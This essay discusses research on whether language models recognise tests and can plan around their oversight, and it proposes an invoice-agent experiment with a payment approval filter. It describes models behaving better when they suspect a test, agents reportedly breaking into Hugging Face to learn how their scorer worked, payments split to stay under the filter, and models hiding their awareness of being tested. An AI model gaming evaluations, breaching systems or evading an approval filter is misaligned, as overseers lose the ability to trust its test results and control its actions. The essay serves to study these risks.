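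A model can behave better during a test without a detailed plan. It may have learned to be more careful whenever a prompt looks artificial, much as a network can learn to respond to a header on its training tasks. To plan around a test, a model also has to know which behaviour the test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

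OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

### Measuring both abilities in one model

Some models seem to be better at recognizing tests than at judging themselves, as expected. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, but it could distinguish tests from real conversations well above chance in Li and colleagues'. Claude Sonnet 5 often mentions being tested, but it belonged to a group of advanced models that, taken together, described themselves no better than smaller models did. These comparisons combine different tasks, however, so one ability may look stronger only because its test was easier.

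Few studies test the same model on both predicting its own output and recognizing text that comes from a test. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, includes questions on both. When Binder and colleagues tried it on their fine-tuned models, the models had improved at predicting their own output but not consistently at the other tasks. This suggests that the two abilities are partly separate, although the dataset doesn't test whether a model can plan around its oversight.

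A better experiment would put both abilities to work on the same job. Suppose researchers give a language model the job of the invoice program in a simulated company, with an approval filter for payments above £10,000. They could then measure four things:

- **Self-prediction.** The model predicts whether it will send, split or hold each of several hundred invoices, and separate copies of it then handle them. Another model makes the same predictions from the same records.
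- **Knowledge of the filter.** The model predicts what the filter would do with each option, including options it rarely chooses. The researchers try every option to check.
- **Knowledge of an ordinary obstacle.** The simulated bank also has a limit, which is just as simple as the filter's and which the model encounters just as often. If limits on self-modelling hide safeguards in particular, the model should know less about the filter than about the bank.
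- **Planning.** The researchers lower the filter's limit to £5,000 and mention this only in the company's ordinary documents. If the model had been splitting payments to stay below £10,000 and now keeps them below £5,000, it is probably using what it knows about the filter.

To compare the predictions fairly, the researchers would have to allow for how hard each task is. One way is to calculate

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

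The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and the ceiling is the best accuracy possible given how random the outcomes are. Suppose the baseline is 60% for both tasks. If the model predicts its own choices with 67% accuracy and the ceiling is 95%, its skill is 0.2. If it predicts the filter with 92% accuracy and the ceiling is 100%, its skill is 0.8.

The researchers could also test whether the errors in self-prediction come from self-reference. They would show the model its own prediction before it chooses in half the trials and withhold it in the other half. If the predictions are equally inaccurate in both halves, the diagonal proof does not explain the errors. If fine-tuning also reduces the errors, a lack of suitable training is the likelier cause.

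The model might recognise the whole simulation as a test and behave better than it would in a real company. The researchers could ask it Li and colleagues' questions afterwards, but a model that hides its awareness might not answer honestly. So the researchers would need to make the simulation as realistic as possible and check the model's activations as well as its answers.
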